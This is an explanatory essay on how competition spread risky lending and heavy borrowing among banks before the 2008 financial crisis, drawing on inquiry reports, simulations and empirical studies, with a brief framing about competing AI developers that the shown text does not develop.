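# Competition and risk-taking among banks and lenders before the 2008 crisis, and what it shows about competing AI developers

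## How mortgage lending and bank borrowing worked before 2008

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 began in the American mortgage market and spread to banks around the world. In the years before the crisis, lenders that loosened their standards and banks that borrowed heavily grew faster than more cautious firms, and many of the cautious firms then did the same. This has some bearing on any industry in which a firm can outgrow its rivals by taking a risk whose harm stays hidden for years. The companies competing to build the most capable AI models may be in such an industry.

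Much of the official evidence comes from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a ten-member bipartisan panel created by a US law in May 2009 to find the causes of the crisis. The panel interviewed more than 700 witnesses and held 19 days of public hearings, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*, a Federal Depository Library Program notice about the panel's final report of January 2011. In its *Conclusions*, the Commission called the crisis avoidable and blamed failures of regulation and corporate governance, excessive borrowing and risk-taking, ill-prepared policymakers and breaches of ethics. Four members dissented. The Commission's staff had published background papers in April 2010, as drafts that the commissioners had not approved.

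### The loans

A standard American mortgage has a fixed interest rate and is repaid in equal monthly payments over 30 years. The lender normally asks for proof of income, a down payment and a record of paying debts on time. Before 2008, a growing share of loans fell short of one or more of these lending standards.

Subprime loans went to people with poor credit histories, but the industry never settled on one definition. *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff paper of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, explains that analysts identified subprime loans by a high interest rate, by the lender's speciality, or by the label on the securities that the loan ended up in. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008), a staff paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that federal guidance of 2001 listed warning signs such as a bankruptcy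 in the past five years or a credit score of 660 or below.

The typical subprime loan was a "2/28," which had a fixed and fairly low rate for two years, then a floating rate for 28. Ashcraft and Schuermann calculate the payments for a borrower who owed $225,000 on the most common version in one 2006 pool. The payment started at $1,566 a month. Even if market interest rates never moved, it rose by 18% after two years, and half a year later it was about a third above its starting level. A household that had spent 40% of its income on the loan would then be spending almost 53%. Ashcraft and Schuermann suggest that lenders made such loans because they expected the borrower to refinance before the payment went up. Refinancing was possible as long as the house was worth more than the debt and somebody was willing to lend.

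For some loans, lenders checked the borrower's stated income only partly or not at all. People in the trade called these "liar's loans". Some were subprime, but they were most common among Alt-A loans, which went to borrowers with good credit scores but were risky in some other way.

An option ARM (an adjustable-rate mortgage with a choice of payments) let the borrower pay less than the interest due. The lender added the unpaid interest to the debt, so the balance grew until the contract required full payments. According to the Commission's staff, option ARMs rose from 5% of new mortgages in 2004 to 9% in 2006. Ashcraft and Schuermann show that subprime pools contained almost no option ARMs, but they made up 42% of the Alt-A loans pooled in 2006.

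Unusual contracts explain only part of the rise in risk. *A Quarter Century of Mortgage Risk* attributes more than half of the increase between 1994 and 2006 to ordinary factors, such as larger loans relative to the house's value and larger payments relative to income. A lender could loosen its standards without offering a new type of contract, for example by accepting a 5% down payment where it had required 10%.

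### From broker to investor

Until the early 1970s, a bank or savings association usually made a mortgage and kept it until the borrower had paid it off. If the borrower stopped paying, the lender took the loss. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010) describes how lenders began selling their loans instead. By 1998 they were selling 64% of them. In securitisation, the buyer pools the loans and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the federal government created for this purpose, bought loans that met their guidelines and guaranteed investors against default. Private pools, where most subprime loans went, typically carried no such guarantee.

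Ashcraft and Schuermann follow one private pool of 3,949 subprime loans, worth $881 million, from the second quarter of 2006. A loan in it might begin with a mortgage broker, who finds the borrower, earns a fee when the loan closes and has no stake in it afterwards. The originator, which makes the loan, was New Century Financial, the country's second-largest subprime lender. An originator earns fees from the borrower and a profit when it sells the loans. For example, it might sell $100 million of loans for $102 million because the buyer wants the future interest. It also promises to buy back any loan that it has misdescribed, but it can keep that promise only if it has the money. By August 2007, New Century had bought back only one loan from this pool, for $184,956.

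The buyer was a subsidiary of Goldman Sachs. As arranger, the bank checks the loans, sells them to a trust created to hold them and markets the trust's securities. It earns fees, plus whatever investors pay above face value, and once it has sold everything it no longer bears the losses. Clayton, a firm that reviewed loans for the banks, rejected 28% of those it looked at between January 2006 and June 2007, but the banks accepted 39% of the rejected loans anyway, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Graphics*. Goldman Sachs's prospectus, which the Commission's staff quote, warned investors that a substantial portion of the loans would be exceptions to New Century's own guidelines.

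Two rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, then graded the securities. The arranger pays for the grade, and the investor relies on it. The agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to 79% of this deal. Another firm, Ocwen, collected the borrowers' payments for a yearly fee of 0.5% of the outstanding debt.

Investors supplied the money and bore most of the losses, in a fixed order. In a simple example from the Commission's staff, AAA securities make up 92% of a pool, AA securities 3%, BBB securities 4% and a bottom slice 1%. If the pool loses 4% of its value, the bottom slice absorbs the first 1%. The BBB holders absorb the other 3% and lose three quarters of their money, while everyone above them is paid in full. Holders of the lower slices earned more interest in return for taking losses earlier. Banks also bought BBB slices from many pools and combined them into new securities called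 collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, most of which they sold as AAA.

Holders of the bottom slice were less exposed to losses than it looks, because they received the interest borrowers paid beyond what the trust owed its investors. In the New Century deal they had collected $16.1 million by August 2007 on a face value of $12.3 million, though Ashcraft and Schuermann caution that they had probably paid more than face value. The Commission found that further along the chain, CDO managers, underwriters, rating agencies and guarantors all collected fees that depended on the dollar volume sold. The guarantors earned theirs by selling protection against defaults on the securities, so failing loans could cost them far more than they had earned.

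### A bank's balance sheet

The banks at the centre of the mortgage securities trade also held these securities themselves, and they bought them with borrowed money. If distant investors had taken all the losses, the crisis might have stayed in the housing market.

Take a bank that owns $90 billion of loans and securities. It has borrowed $87 billion of that. The remaining $3 billion is its equity, the owners' own money, which absorbs losses before any lender to the bank loses a cent. Leverage is total assets divided by equity, here 30. If the assets fall in value by 3.3%, the equity is gone. A bank with the same assets and $9 billion of equity has a leverage of 10, and the same fall leaves it with $6 billion. (Leverage magnifies gains in the same way, which is its attraction.)

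A bank's risk also depends on how soon its borrowed money falls due. Short-term funding is borrowing that the lender can decline to renew within days or weeks, or in the extreme case the next morning. Suppose the first bank must renew $20 billion every night, and its assets lose 2% of their value. It still has $1.2 billion of equity, but its overnight lenders cannot see what it holds, so they worry about its solvency and decline to renew. The bank now has to sell assets quickly to raise $20 billion. If it gets only 94 cents on the dollar, it loses about $1.3 billion, which is more than its remaining equity, and it becomes insolvent within a day.

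The real cases were close to this. The Commission found that the five big investment banks (Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley) operated with "extraordinarily thin capital", and that firms depended on tens of billions of dollars of overnight loans secured by subprime securities. Lehman's property holdings were more than four times its equity.

Specialist mortgage lenders had the same weakness on a smaller scale. They took no deposits, so they borrowed from a bank to fund each loan until they could sell it. The bank might lend $9 million against $10 million of mortgages, and the lender supplied the other $1 million. When the bank grew nervous and demanded more security, the lender had to produce cash at once. Ashcraft and Schuermann attribute much of the failure of dozens of these lenders in early 2007 to such demands.

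### From 2001 to September 2008

In 2001, subprime and Alt-A loans made up 12% of new mortgage lending. Interest rates fell until mid-2003, and Americans refinanced on a huge scale, mostly with ordinary loans. After the refinancing boom ended, subprime and Alt-A lending kept growing while ordinary lending shrank. The figures below come from Ashcraft and Schuermann, and the documentation columns cover only loans that went into private pools.

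| Year | Subprime lending ($ billion) | Alt-A lending ($ billion) | Subprime loans without full documentation | Alt-A loans without full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 190 | 60 | 28.5% | 65.2% |
| 2002 | 231 | 68 | 34.1% | 64.0% |
| 2003 | 335 | 85 | 36.1% | 67.0% |
| 2004 | 540 | 200 | 37.8% | 67.6% |
| 2005 | 625 | 380 | 41.7% | 72.6% |
| 2006 | 600 | 400 | 42.3% | 83.6% |

By 2006, subprime loans alone made up 23.5% of all new mortgages, by the Commission's count. House prices rose from 1998 until 2006, then fell across the country. According to the Commission's staff, the rise was larger, after inflation, than any earlier one in data going back to 1920.

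Falling house prices left many subprime borrowers without a way out of their loans. An economist named Cagan estimated in 2007 that 22% of subprime borrowers had no equity in their homes, and Ashcraft and Schuermann read his figures as implying that a further 10% drop in prices could leave half of all subprime borrowers owing more than their house was worth. Defaults rose sharply in 2007. New Century failed to meet a demand for more collateral on 2 March and filed for bankruptcy on 2 April. Two Bear Stearns hedge funds collapsed in June, and in the week of 9 July the rating agencies downgraded securities from almost half of the comparable 2006 deals. By August, 7.6% of the loans left in the New Century pool were in foreclosure, though no borrower with a 2/28 loan had yet reached the first payment increase. Ashcraft and Schuermann projected that the pool would lose about 9% of its value over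 its life, or 17% on harsher assumptions.

Short-term lenders withdrew next. The market for asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt backed by loans and securities, shrank by nearly $400 billion in the second half of 2007. Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 after its cash and other liquid funds fell by $16 billion in four days, according to the Commission. In September 2008 the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and the government rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG), which had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. By the time the Commission reported in early 2011, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and another four and a half million were in foreclosure or seriously behind on their payments.

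### What competitive selection requires

A practice spreads by competitive selection when it becomes more common because the firms that use it grow faster, find imitators or outlast the others. This requires that firms differ in their practices, that some practices bring faster growth than others, and that the practices last, either because firms keep them or because other firms copy them. Risky practices can spread this way even if nobody in the industry wants more risk overall.

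Mortgage lenders differed in the kinds of loans they made. Independent mortgage companies made about 30% of all home loans from 2004 to 2006 but about half of the higher-priced ones, most of them subprime, according to the Commission's staff. It is harder to show that looser lending caused faster growth. New Century's lending grew by 59% a year between 2000 and 2004, but Ashcraft and Schuermann attribute much of that growth to an automated online application system. A fast-growing firm can have several unusual practices, and only one of them may be the reason for its growth.

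A practice can spread by three routes, and each leaves different evidence. One route is the faster growth of firms that already use it. Suppose strict lenders make 80% of loans and loose lenders make 20%, and that the strict ones grow by 5% a year and the loose ones by 59%, New Century's rate. After four years the loose lenders make 57% of all loans, even though no firm has changed its rules. The evidence of this route is a shift in market shares.

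A firm can copy a competitor by changing its own rules after the competitor gains on it. Ashcraft and Schuermann suspect that this happened among the fund managers who bought the securities. They suggest that the first buyers could judge the loans for themselves, and that other managers, after falling behind in performance comparisons, bought the same securities without doing the same checking, which would have made the later purchases more dangerous than the first.

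The last route is exit, when a firm closes, sells itself or leaves a line of business, and its way of working goes with it. During a boom, exit can remove cautious lenders who no longer find enough customers on their terms, while in a crash it removes less cautious ones. Independent companies' share of higher-priced loans fell from 46% in 2006 to 21% in 2007, but by then their loans were already in the mortgage pools.

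## Why riskier banks grew faster until the losses came

### How borrowing raises the return on equity

A bank's return on equity is its profit for the year as a percentage of the owners' own money. Suppose a bank has equity of E and leverage of L. It owns assets worth L × E, and it has borrowed (L − 1) × E to pay for them. It earns the asset return on everything it owns and pays the funding cost on everything it has borrowed. Dividing the difference by E gives:

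return on equity = leverage × asset return − (leverage − 1) × funding cost

Suppose a cautious bank has leverage of 12 and a riskier bank has leverage of 30. Both own the same kind of loans, which earn 5% a year, and both borrow at 4%. The cautious bank's return on equity is 12 × 5% − 11 × 4%, or 16%. The riskier bank's is 30 × 5% − 29 × 4%, or 34%. The riskier bank earns more because it collects the one-point gap between 5% and 4% on $29 of borrowed money for each dollar of its own, compared with $11 at the cautious bank, and not because it is better at choosing borrowers.

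The formula ignores wages and other running costs, but its results are realistic in size. *Judging Banks' Risk by the Profits They Report* (Meiselman, Nagel and Purnanandam, 2023) gives figures for 407 listed US banks in 2006. Their median leverage was 13.4, and their median pre-tax return on equity was just under 20%.

If a bank keeps all its profits and holds its leverage steady, its equity and lending both grow at the rate of its return on equity. After seven years, the cautious bank has 2.8 times the equity it started with, and the leveraged bank has 7.8 times. Real banks grow more slowly than this because they pay out part of their profits. In the sample of 407, dividends and share repurchases averaged 7.3% of equity in 2006.

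Now suppose that in a bad year the loans lose 6% of their value. After the 5% interest, the asset return is −1%.

| | Cautious bank (leverage 12) | Leveraged bank (leverage 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity in an ordinary year | 16% | 34% |
| Return on equity in the bad year | −56% | −146% |
| Loan losses in one year that wipe out the equity | 9.7% of assets | 4.5% of assets |
| Equity after seven ordinary years, starting from 1 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
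| Equity after six ordinary years and one bad year | 1.1 | 0 |

The bad year ruins the leveraged bank. Its owners can lose no more than their equity, so its lenders lose money too. The cautious bank loses more than half of its equity but survives.

If each year has a 5% chance of being such a year, independently of the others, the chance of getting through seven years without one is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. The leveraged bank will therefore probably look like the better business for seven years. The chance that it has been ruined does not pass 50% until the fourteenth year.

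Seven good years are also weak evidence about how risky a bank is. A bank with a 1% yearly chance of ruin survives seven years 93% of the time, and a bank with a 5% chance still survives 70% of the time. Watching many banks adds little if they all own similar loans, because they would all have clean records until the same bad year hit them.

High leverage need not be a mistake from the owners' point of view. Averaged over good and bad years, a dollar of equity in the leveraged bank grows by 27% a year in this example, against 12% in the cautious bank. An investor who spreads money over many companies might accept the occasional ruin for that. (The bargain is better still when lenders to the bank expect the government to repay them, and so charge too little for the risk.)

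### How faster growth changes an industry

An equation from the study of evolution describes how a difference in growth changes the make-up of an industry:

ds/dt = s(g − average g)

Here s is the market share of the firms that follow some practice, g is their growth rate, and the average is taken over the whole industry, weighted by firm size. ds/dt is the rate at which the share changes. The share rises whenever these firms grow faster than average, whatever the reason.

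Suppose that cautious and leveraged banks each start with half of all bank assets. Leveraged banks grow 34% a year and the initial average is 25%, so their share of assets at first rises by 0.5 × (34% − 25%), or 4.5 percentage points a year. With yearly compounding, it reaches 73% after seven years. The industry's leverage (total assets divided by total equity) rises from 17 to 21, although no bank has changed its own leverage.

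A practice that starts rare spreads slowly at first. If leveraged banks begin with 10% of assets, they gain about 1.4 percentage points in the first year and hold 23% after seven years. The cautious banks may hardly notice, especially since they are growing at 16% themselves.

The equation's main weakness is that it takes the growth rates as given. A bank that grows by 34% a year has to find 34% more loans to make or buy every year, and as lenders compete to lend more money to the same borrowers, the return on those loans should fall. The equation also describes only growth and, if g turns sharply negative, collapse, so it leaves out a bank that changes its policy after watching a competitor.

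### A simulated market of leveraged funds

Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, built a simulated market in which growth rates depend on what everyone else is doing. It contains a single asset with a true value of 1, a crowd of "noise traders" who buy and sell almost at random, and a number of investment funds that try to buy the asset when it is cheap. Each period runs roughly as follows:

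1. The noise traders decide how much to spend. Their spending wanders, but it tends to drift back to a level at which the price equals the true value.
2. Each fund compares the price with the true value. If the asset is too expensive, the fund holds only cash. If it is cheap, the fund takes a position equal to its wealth × the size of the discount × a fixed number that the economists call its aggression.
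3. When the position is larger than the fund's wealth, a bank lends the difference at zero interest, up to a maximum leverage.
4. The price settles where total demand equals the fixed supply. A fund whose leverage has risen above the maximum must sell enough of the asset to get back under it.
5. Outside investors look at each fund's recent returns, with the latest ones counting most. They add money to funds that have beaten a benchmark of 0.5% per period and take money out of the others.
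6. A fund that falls below a tenth of its starting wealth closes. After 100 periods, a new fund with the same aggression takes its place.

The funds all follow the same strategy and differ only in aggression. If the price is 0.9, a discount of 0.1 from the asset's value of 1, a fund with an aggression of 5 puts half of its wealth into the asset and borrows nothing, while a fund with an aggression of 50 takes a position worth five times its wealth. If the price then jumps back to 1, the first fund gains about 6% and the second about 56%. The aggressive fund also grows because it attracts more of the outside investors' money.

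The danger comes from forced sales. Suppose a fund has $10 of its own money and $40 of debt, at a maximum leverage of 5. If the price falls by 5%, its assets are worth $47.50 and its own money shrinks to $7.50. It may now hold only $37.50 of assets, so it has to sell $10 worth, or about a fifth of its holdings. That pushes the price down further and may take other funds over their limits. A fund without debt, by contrast, buys more as the price falls.

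In one run, Thurner and colleagues simulated ten funds with aggression levels from 5 to 50, in steps of 5. All had a maximum leverage of 20 and the same small starting wealth. The most aggressive funds grew fastest at first. As the funds got richer, their own buying pushed the asset's price up towards its true value, and their profits shrank. A series of crashes then destroyed mainly the funds with the most debt. Twice, around periods 10,000 and 25,000, a crash wiped out all but the two least aggressive funds. The fund with an aggression level of 10 then dominated the market for long stretches.

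In the crashes that Thurner and colleagues examine closely, the noise traders' behaviour just beforehand was ordinary, and similar swings had done no harm earlier. The later swings led to crashes because aggressive funds had come to hold more of the wealth, so more of the asset was held by funds that would have to sell. The crash brought average leverage back down, and the build-up could start again.

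To find out whether a single fund gains by borrowing more than its rivals, Thurner and colleagues gave all ten funds the same aggression of 20 and capped nine of them at a leverage of 3. They varied the tenth fund's cap from 1 to 10 and averaged the results over 50 simulations of 100,000 periods each. Whenever its cap was above 3, the tenth fund gave its investors higher returns than the other funds did, and so it attracted more capital. The averages cover whole runs, so they include its losses from any crashes. A fund in this position has a good reason to borrow more, even though a market in which most funds do so is prone to collapse.

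The other nine funds stayed at 3 throughout, so the experiment does not measure what happens to the tenth fund's advantage once its rivals respond. Thurner and colleagues write that in reality other managers would come under pressure to raise their leverage. That is plausible, but no fund in the model can change its own aggression or copy another fund. A practice spreads only when the funds that use it grow, and a crash makes it less common only by closing some of them. The economists also built the return of aggressive funds after a crash into the model.

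The model is also about investment funds, not mortgage banks. The funds know the asset's true value, which never changes, and they are right that the asset is underpriced. They lose money because they have to sell too early. Many mortgage lenders before 2008 had lent to people who could not repay, and those loans would have lost money even without forced sales. The model also has no depositors and no lending standards to loosen. Its banks lend to the funds for free, absorb the losses when a fund defaults and carry on lending as before, whereas in 2007 and 2008 lenders withdrew.

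The forced sales also depend on a particular kind of loan contract. Thurner and colleagues note that the spiral would not start if a failed fund handed the asset to its bank and the bank kept it. Something like this happened when the Bear Stearns hedge funds failed in 2007. The bank tried to sell the underlying securities, found hardly any buyers and gave up.

### How much the banks had borrowed

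Before the crisis, leverage differed a lot between types of firm, and it did not rise everywhere. Among the listed US banks studied by Meiselman and colleagues, median leverage was 16.9 in 1986 and 13.4 in 2006. By this measure, the typical listed bank was less indebted before the mortgage crisis than before the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s. The highest leverage of any bank in the 2006 sample was 26.

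The five large investment banks borrowed far more. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that by one measure their leverage in 2007 was as high as 40 to 1. In Europe, Deutsche Bank and UBS both reported total assets of roughly 50 times their equity at the end of 2007. These figures somewhat overstate the gap between the US and European banks, because US accounting rules let banks offset many derivative contracts against each other before totaling their assets, while the international rules generally did not.

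Leverage on particular securities could be even higher. Thurner and colleagues report that in 2006 a buyer of AAA mortgage securities could reach a leverage of 60, putting down less than $2 for every $100 of securities. For riskier mortgage securities, the figure was 16. These figures apply to single purchases, so a bank could make some of them while its overall leverage stayed much lower.

Published ratios can also miss borrowing that a bank has moved into a separate company. If a bank moves a third of its assets and an equal amount of debt to such a company, its reported leverage falls, but its owners may still bear the losses if the bank has promised to support the company. Meiselman and colleagues point out that the return on equity does not change, because the profits still flow back to the bank, so they prefer return on equity as a sign of risk.

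The economists Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found that securities firms raise their leverage in good times. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) cites this finding as one reason why such firms might be vulnerable when a boom ends. Rising asset prices on their own would reduce leverage. If the bank in the earlier example, with $90 billion of assets and $3 billion of equity, gains 1% on its assets, its equity grows to $3.9 billion and its leverage falls from 30 to about 23. To get back to 30, it has to borrow another $26 billion and buy assets with it. To raise its leverage above 30, it has to borrow and buy even more.

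If the assets instead lose 1%, the bank's leverage jumps to about 42, and it must sell $26 billion of assets to get back to 30. When many banks behave this way, they push prices up in good times by buying and down in bad times by selling.

Banks borrow more in booms partly because they and their lenders set limits according to recent price swings, and prices tend to be calm in a boom. Thurner and colleagues simulated lenders who allowed more leverage in calm markets and less in turbulent ones, but never more than a fixed cap would allow. With caps between 7 and 15, more funds defaulted under this rule than under the fixed cap alone, because all the lenders tightened at once and forced everybody to sell. The same rule would be sensible for a single lender to a single fund.

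### The dispute over the 2004 capital rule

A rule change may be a simpler explanation for some of the rise in leverage. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, let the largest ones use their own risk models to calculate the capital their brokerage subsidiaries needed. After the crisis, a popular account held that the old rule had limited the investment banks to a leverage of about 12 and that the SEC had removed the limit. If that account is right, the investment banks borrowed more because a regulator allowed it, and competition would explain less of the rise.

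Erik Sirri, who headed the SEC division in charge of the rule, denied this in a 2009 speech, saying that the SEC had not undone any leverage restriction. The older rule applied to the brokerage subsidiaries and did not cap the group's total assets. In a 2012 review of 21 books on the crisis, the economist Andrew Lo used the popular account as an example of a mistake that experts had repeated without checking. He pointed out that several of the firms had been more leveraged in the late 1990s than in 2006.

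Evidence from an earlier crisis supports Lo's point about timing. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that the financial firms that lost most in 1998 also tended to lose most in 2007 and 2008. They conclude that part of the banks' poor performance came from features the banks had before the SEC's change and the period's other deregulation. But most of the firms they studied were ordinary banks, which the SEC's rule did not affect.

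The new rule could still have weakened the subsidiaries' capital without lifting any cap on the parent company. Meiselman and colleagues argue that when regulators rely on risk models, banks have a reason to understate their risks and plenty of room to do so. But the rule is a poor explanation for leverage that was already high in 1998, and it cannot explain borrowing by European banks that the SEC did not supervise.

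### Whether success before the crisis predicted losses in it

If risk explains the high profits and fast growth before 2007, the banks that looked best in 2006 should have done worst afterwards. Economists have tested this with profits, share prices and loan growth.

Meiselman and colleagues start from the idea that in a competitive market, a kind of loan that pays more than a safe investment in ordinary years has to pay less in bad years, or everyone would buy it until the advantage disappeared. In the example of the cautious and leveraged banks, the loans earn one point more than the 4% funding cost in an ordinary year and five points less in the bad year. Leverage multiplies both numbers, so the cautious bank earns 12 points more than 4% in ordinary years and 60 points less in the bad one, while the leveraged bank earns 30 points more and 150 points less. An outsider who sees only the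 profits could therefore estimate the danger without knowing whether it comes from risky loans or heavy borrowing.

To test this, they compared the 2006 return on equity of 407 banks with how the banks' shares did on the worst days of the crisis. They counted a day as bad if an index of financial shares did worse than on 95% of days between 1926 and 2014. There were 170 such days between September 2007 and September 2010, and the average bank's shares fell by 1.9% on them. A bank whose return on equity had been one standard deviation higher in 2006 (about ten percentage points) did worse by 0.53 standard deviations, an extra fall of almost one percentage point per bad day.

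The same relationship appeared in the savings and loan crisis, with a figure of 0.37, and in the 2023 run on regional banks, with 0.18. Meiselman and colleagues had drafted the paper before the 2023 crisis began, so they could not have designed the method to fit it. Part of the effect reflects leverage, but a substantial part remains after they allow for it. Their measure did much better than risk-weighted assets, the official measure, which weights each asset by how risky regulators consider it.

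A bank can also be very profitable because it is well run or has little local competition, and neither need put it in danger. Meiselman and colleagues tried to account for this by excluding credit card lenders and banks that earn most of their income from trust services, since both tend to make high profits without taking the same risks. They also compared each bank with itself across different crises, and the relationship was weaker but still there. In the mortgage crisis, return on equity accounted for 28% of the variation between banks. That is a lot for a single accounting measure, but many profitable banks did better than it predicted.

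Shareholders had rewarded the most vulnerable banks before the crisis. Beltratti and Stulz (2009), in *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, studied 98 banks in 20 countries, each with more than $50 billion of assets. From July 2007 to December 2008, the banks' shares lost 54% on average. The worst-performing quarter lost 87% after gaining 33% in 2006, while the best-performing quarter lost 17% after gaining 8%.

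Beltratti and Stulz think that investors in 2006 valued things such as a successful securitisation business and did not foresee the losses these would bring. They found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis, which fits the idea that taking these risks looked like good management at the time. They found no support for the common view that weak boards were to blame.

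Their evidence on leverage is less consistent. In the 2009 draft, banks with more regulatory capital did better, but the plain ratio of equity to assets made no significant difference among the largest banks. In the published version, *The credit crisis around the globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012), banks that started with less leverage did better. In both versions, banks that relied on customers' deposits, which tend to stay put, lost less than those that borrowed short-term in the money markets.

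Growth in lending had a similar relationship to later losses, and did so long before the mortgage boom. In *Why does fast loan growth predict poor performance for banks?*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016) sorted listed US banks by their loan growth over three years, using data from 1972 onwards. Over the next three years, shares in the fastest-growing quarter of banks returned over 5% a year less than shares in the slowest-growing quarter.

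In the year the banks were sorted by growth, the fast growers earned a much higher return on assets than the slow growers and set aside less money for bad loans. By the third year after that, the fast growers were setting aside more and earning a lower return on assets, with a gap of about a fifth of the average bank's return. The result comes mainly from loans that the banks made themselves, so mergers do not explain it.

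The fast-growing banks did not set aside more money for their loans, as they should have if they knew the loans were worse. Investors did not mark down the banks' shares in advance, as well-informed investors should have, and stock market analysts were also too optimistic about these banks. Fahlenbrach and colleagues conclude that the banks and their investors mostly did not understand the risk. They consider whether loan officers or executives knew about the risk and hid it because of how the banks paid them, but doubt that boards, auditors and regulators would all have missed this for 40 years.

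The banks kept the loans in this study on their own books, so the result does not depend on lenders passing bad loans to investors. For the same reason, it is weaker evidence about the specialist mortgage lenders, which sold most of the loans they made.

### What the 1998 crisis left in place

In the simulation, a crash removes the most aggressive funds and leverage starts again from a low level. The crisis of 1998 did not have this effect on American banks. That August, Russia defaulted on its debt and Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with very high leverage, lost 44% of its capital. Shares in the 347 financial firms that Fahlenbrach and colleagues study in *This Time Is the Same* fell by an average of 26% from the start of August to their low point, then rose by an average of 18% over the next six months.

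Firms that lost more in the 1998 crisis also tended to lose more in the next one. Richard Fuld, who ran Lehman Brothers in both crises, said in March 2008, "We learned a ton in '98," but Lehman was bankrupt six months later. Across the sample, each percentage point that a firm's shares lost in 1998 was associated with a further loss of 0.66 percentage points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. Of the 347 firms, 26 (7.5%) failed by the end of 2009. A firm whose 1998 return was one standard deviation worse was five percentage points more likely to fail.

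Fahlenbrach and colleagues ran the same comparison with share returns from 1997, when there was no crisis, and found that those returns predicted nothing. The original result held whether or not the same chief executive was still in charge, and it came entirely from the larger half of the banks.

Fifty-one firms were in the worst-performing third in both crises. In the three years before the mortgage crisis, their assets grew about 70% faster than those of the other firms, and their leverage was about 30% higher. Short-term borrowing made up 18% of what they owed in 2006, compared with 8.5% at the others. The same differences existed before 1998. Leverage by itself did not predict which firms would fail, so the combination of heavy borrowing, short-term funding and fast growth probably made these firms fragile.

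The sample includes only firms that still existed in 2006, so it omits any that disappeared earlier, perhaps because of what happened in 1998. Still, enough vulnerable firms survived to be identifiable in 2006, and they had grown faster than the others over those eight years.

The two studies by Fahlenbrach and colleagues do not fully agree. The firms that did badly in both crises had something lasting in common, whereas in the longer study of loan growth, many banks grew quickly at some times and slowly at others. A lasting difference in leverage or funding can spread through an industry because the firms that have it grow faster. But a cautious bank that suddenly starts lending much more has changed its behaviour, and it might be responding to a rival or acting on its own optimism about the housing market.

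## Did new competitors make existing lenders loosen their standards?

In 2004, a federal rule freed some mortgage lenders from state law while their competitors still had to obey it. This difference helps show whether lenders were reacting to their rivals, which a correlation between competition and loose lending cannot do.

### Why a bank might stop checking applicants

Checking applicants costs money, so it is worthwhile only if enough of them are bad risks. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006), in *Lending Booms and Lending Standards*, modelled a market in which each bank knows from experience which of its own past customers repay. It rejects the bad ones, who then apply to other banks, which cannot tell them apart from first-time borrowers. The share of bad risks among a bank's new applicants therefore depends on how many are first-time borrowers, most of whom are sound, and how many are people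 whom a rival has rejected.

Suppose that a good loan earns the bank $3,000 and a bad loan costs it $10,000. Checking an applicant costs $1,500 and is always accurate. One newcomer in ten is a bad risk, and so are all 20 people a rival has rejected. The bank should check its applicants if more than 15% of them are bad risks, because 15% of $10,000 is $1,500.

| | Quiet year | Boom year |
|---|---|---|
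| Newcomers | 80 | 480 |
| People rejected by the rival | 20 | 20 |
| Bad risks among all applicants | 28 of 100 (28%) | 68 of 500 (13.6%) |
| Profit if the bank checks everyone | $66,000 | $546,000 |
| Profit if the bank lends to everyone | −$64,000 | $616,000 |

The bank checks everyone in the quiet year and makes no bad loans. It stops checking once there are more than 340 newcomers, so in the boom year it makes 68 bad loans. The newcomers are no worse than before, and the bank has neither made a mistake nor copied anyone.

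Because the example holds interest rates fixed, it makes the boom look better for banks than the model does. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez find that when standards fall, banks lend more but earn less, and the risk of financial instability rises. They also find that banks and borrowers together are better off, at least before counting the cost of a crisis. By contrast, in Petriconi's model in *Bank Competition, Information Choice and Inefficient Lending Booms* (2012), more competition leads to wasteful lending booms when interest rates are low and lenders can sell the collateral for a good price.

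More rivals can also make a bank stricter. If three rivals had each rejected 20 people in the boom year, 108 of the bank's 540 applicants, or 20%, would be bad risks, so the bank would go back to checking applicants. Economists published models with this kind of result in the 1990s. But a bank that fears losing customers to a new competitor may knowingly accept worse loans to keep its market share. Theory alone does not show which effect is stronger.

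### Denial rates in American cities

Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, looked for these effects in more than 50 million American mortgage applications that federal law required lenders to report. The applications came from 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. The paper measured lending standards mainly by the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders turned down. This rate averaged 18% for prime lenders and 50% for lenders on a government list of subprime specialists.

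They compared each area with itself over time, removed changes common to the whole country, and allowed for local incomes, unemployment, population and house prices. A falling denial rate could still mean that better applicants were coming forward, so they worked out how lenders had weighed applicants' characteristics in 2000 and used the same weights to predict denials in later years. If actual denials fell below the prediction, standards had probably loosened. This method gave much the same results, although the data did not include credit scores, so some differences between applicants remained hidden.

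In the subprime market, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of applications, to about three and a half times as many, was associated with a denial rate four percentage points lower. A doubling would correspond to a fall of only about two points. An increase of about 65% in the number of lenders in an area was associated with a fall of three points. Among prime lenders, the number of competitors made no significant difference. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues suggest that this is because prime borrowers have good public credit records, so a bank has less to fear from what its rivals know.

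Dell'Ariccia and colleagues also looked at how existing lenders responded when new ones moved into their area. When newcomers' share of subprime applications was ten percentage points higher, the existing subprime lenders' denial rate was about 1.5 points lower. For prime lenders the difference was only about 0.2 points. The newcomers paid slightly less for their funding (2.7% of what they owed, against 2.9%). The researchers suggest that small local lenders had to lower their standards to compete with national firms.

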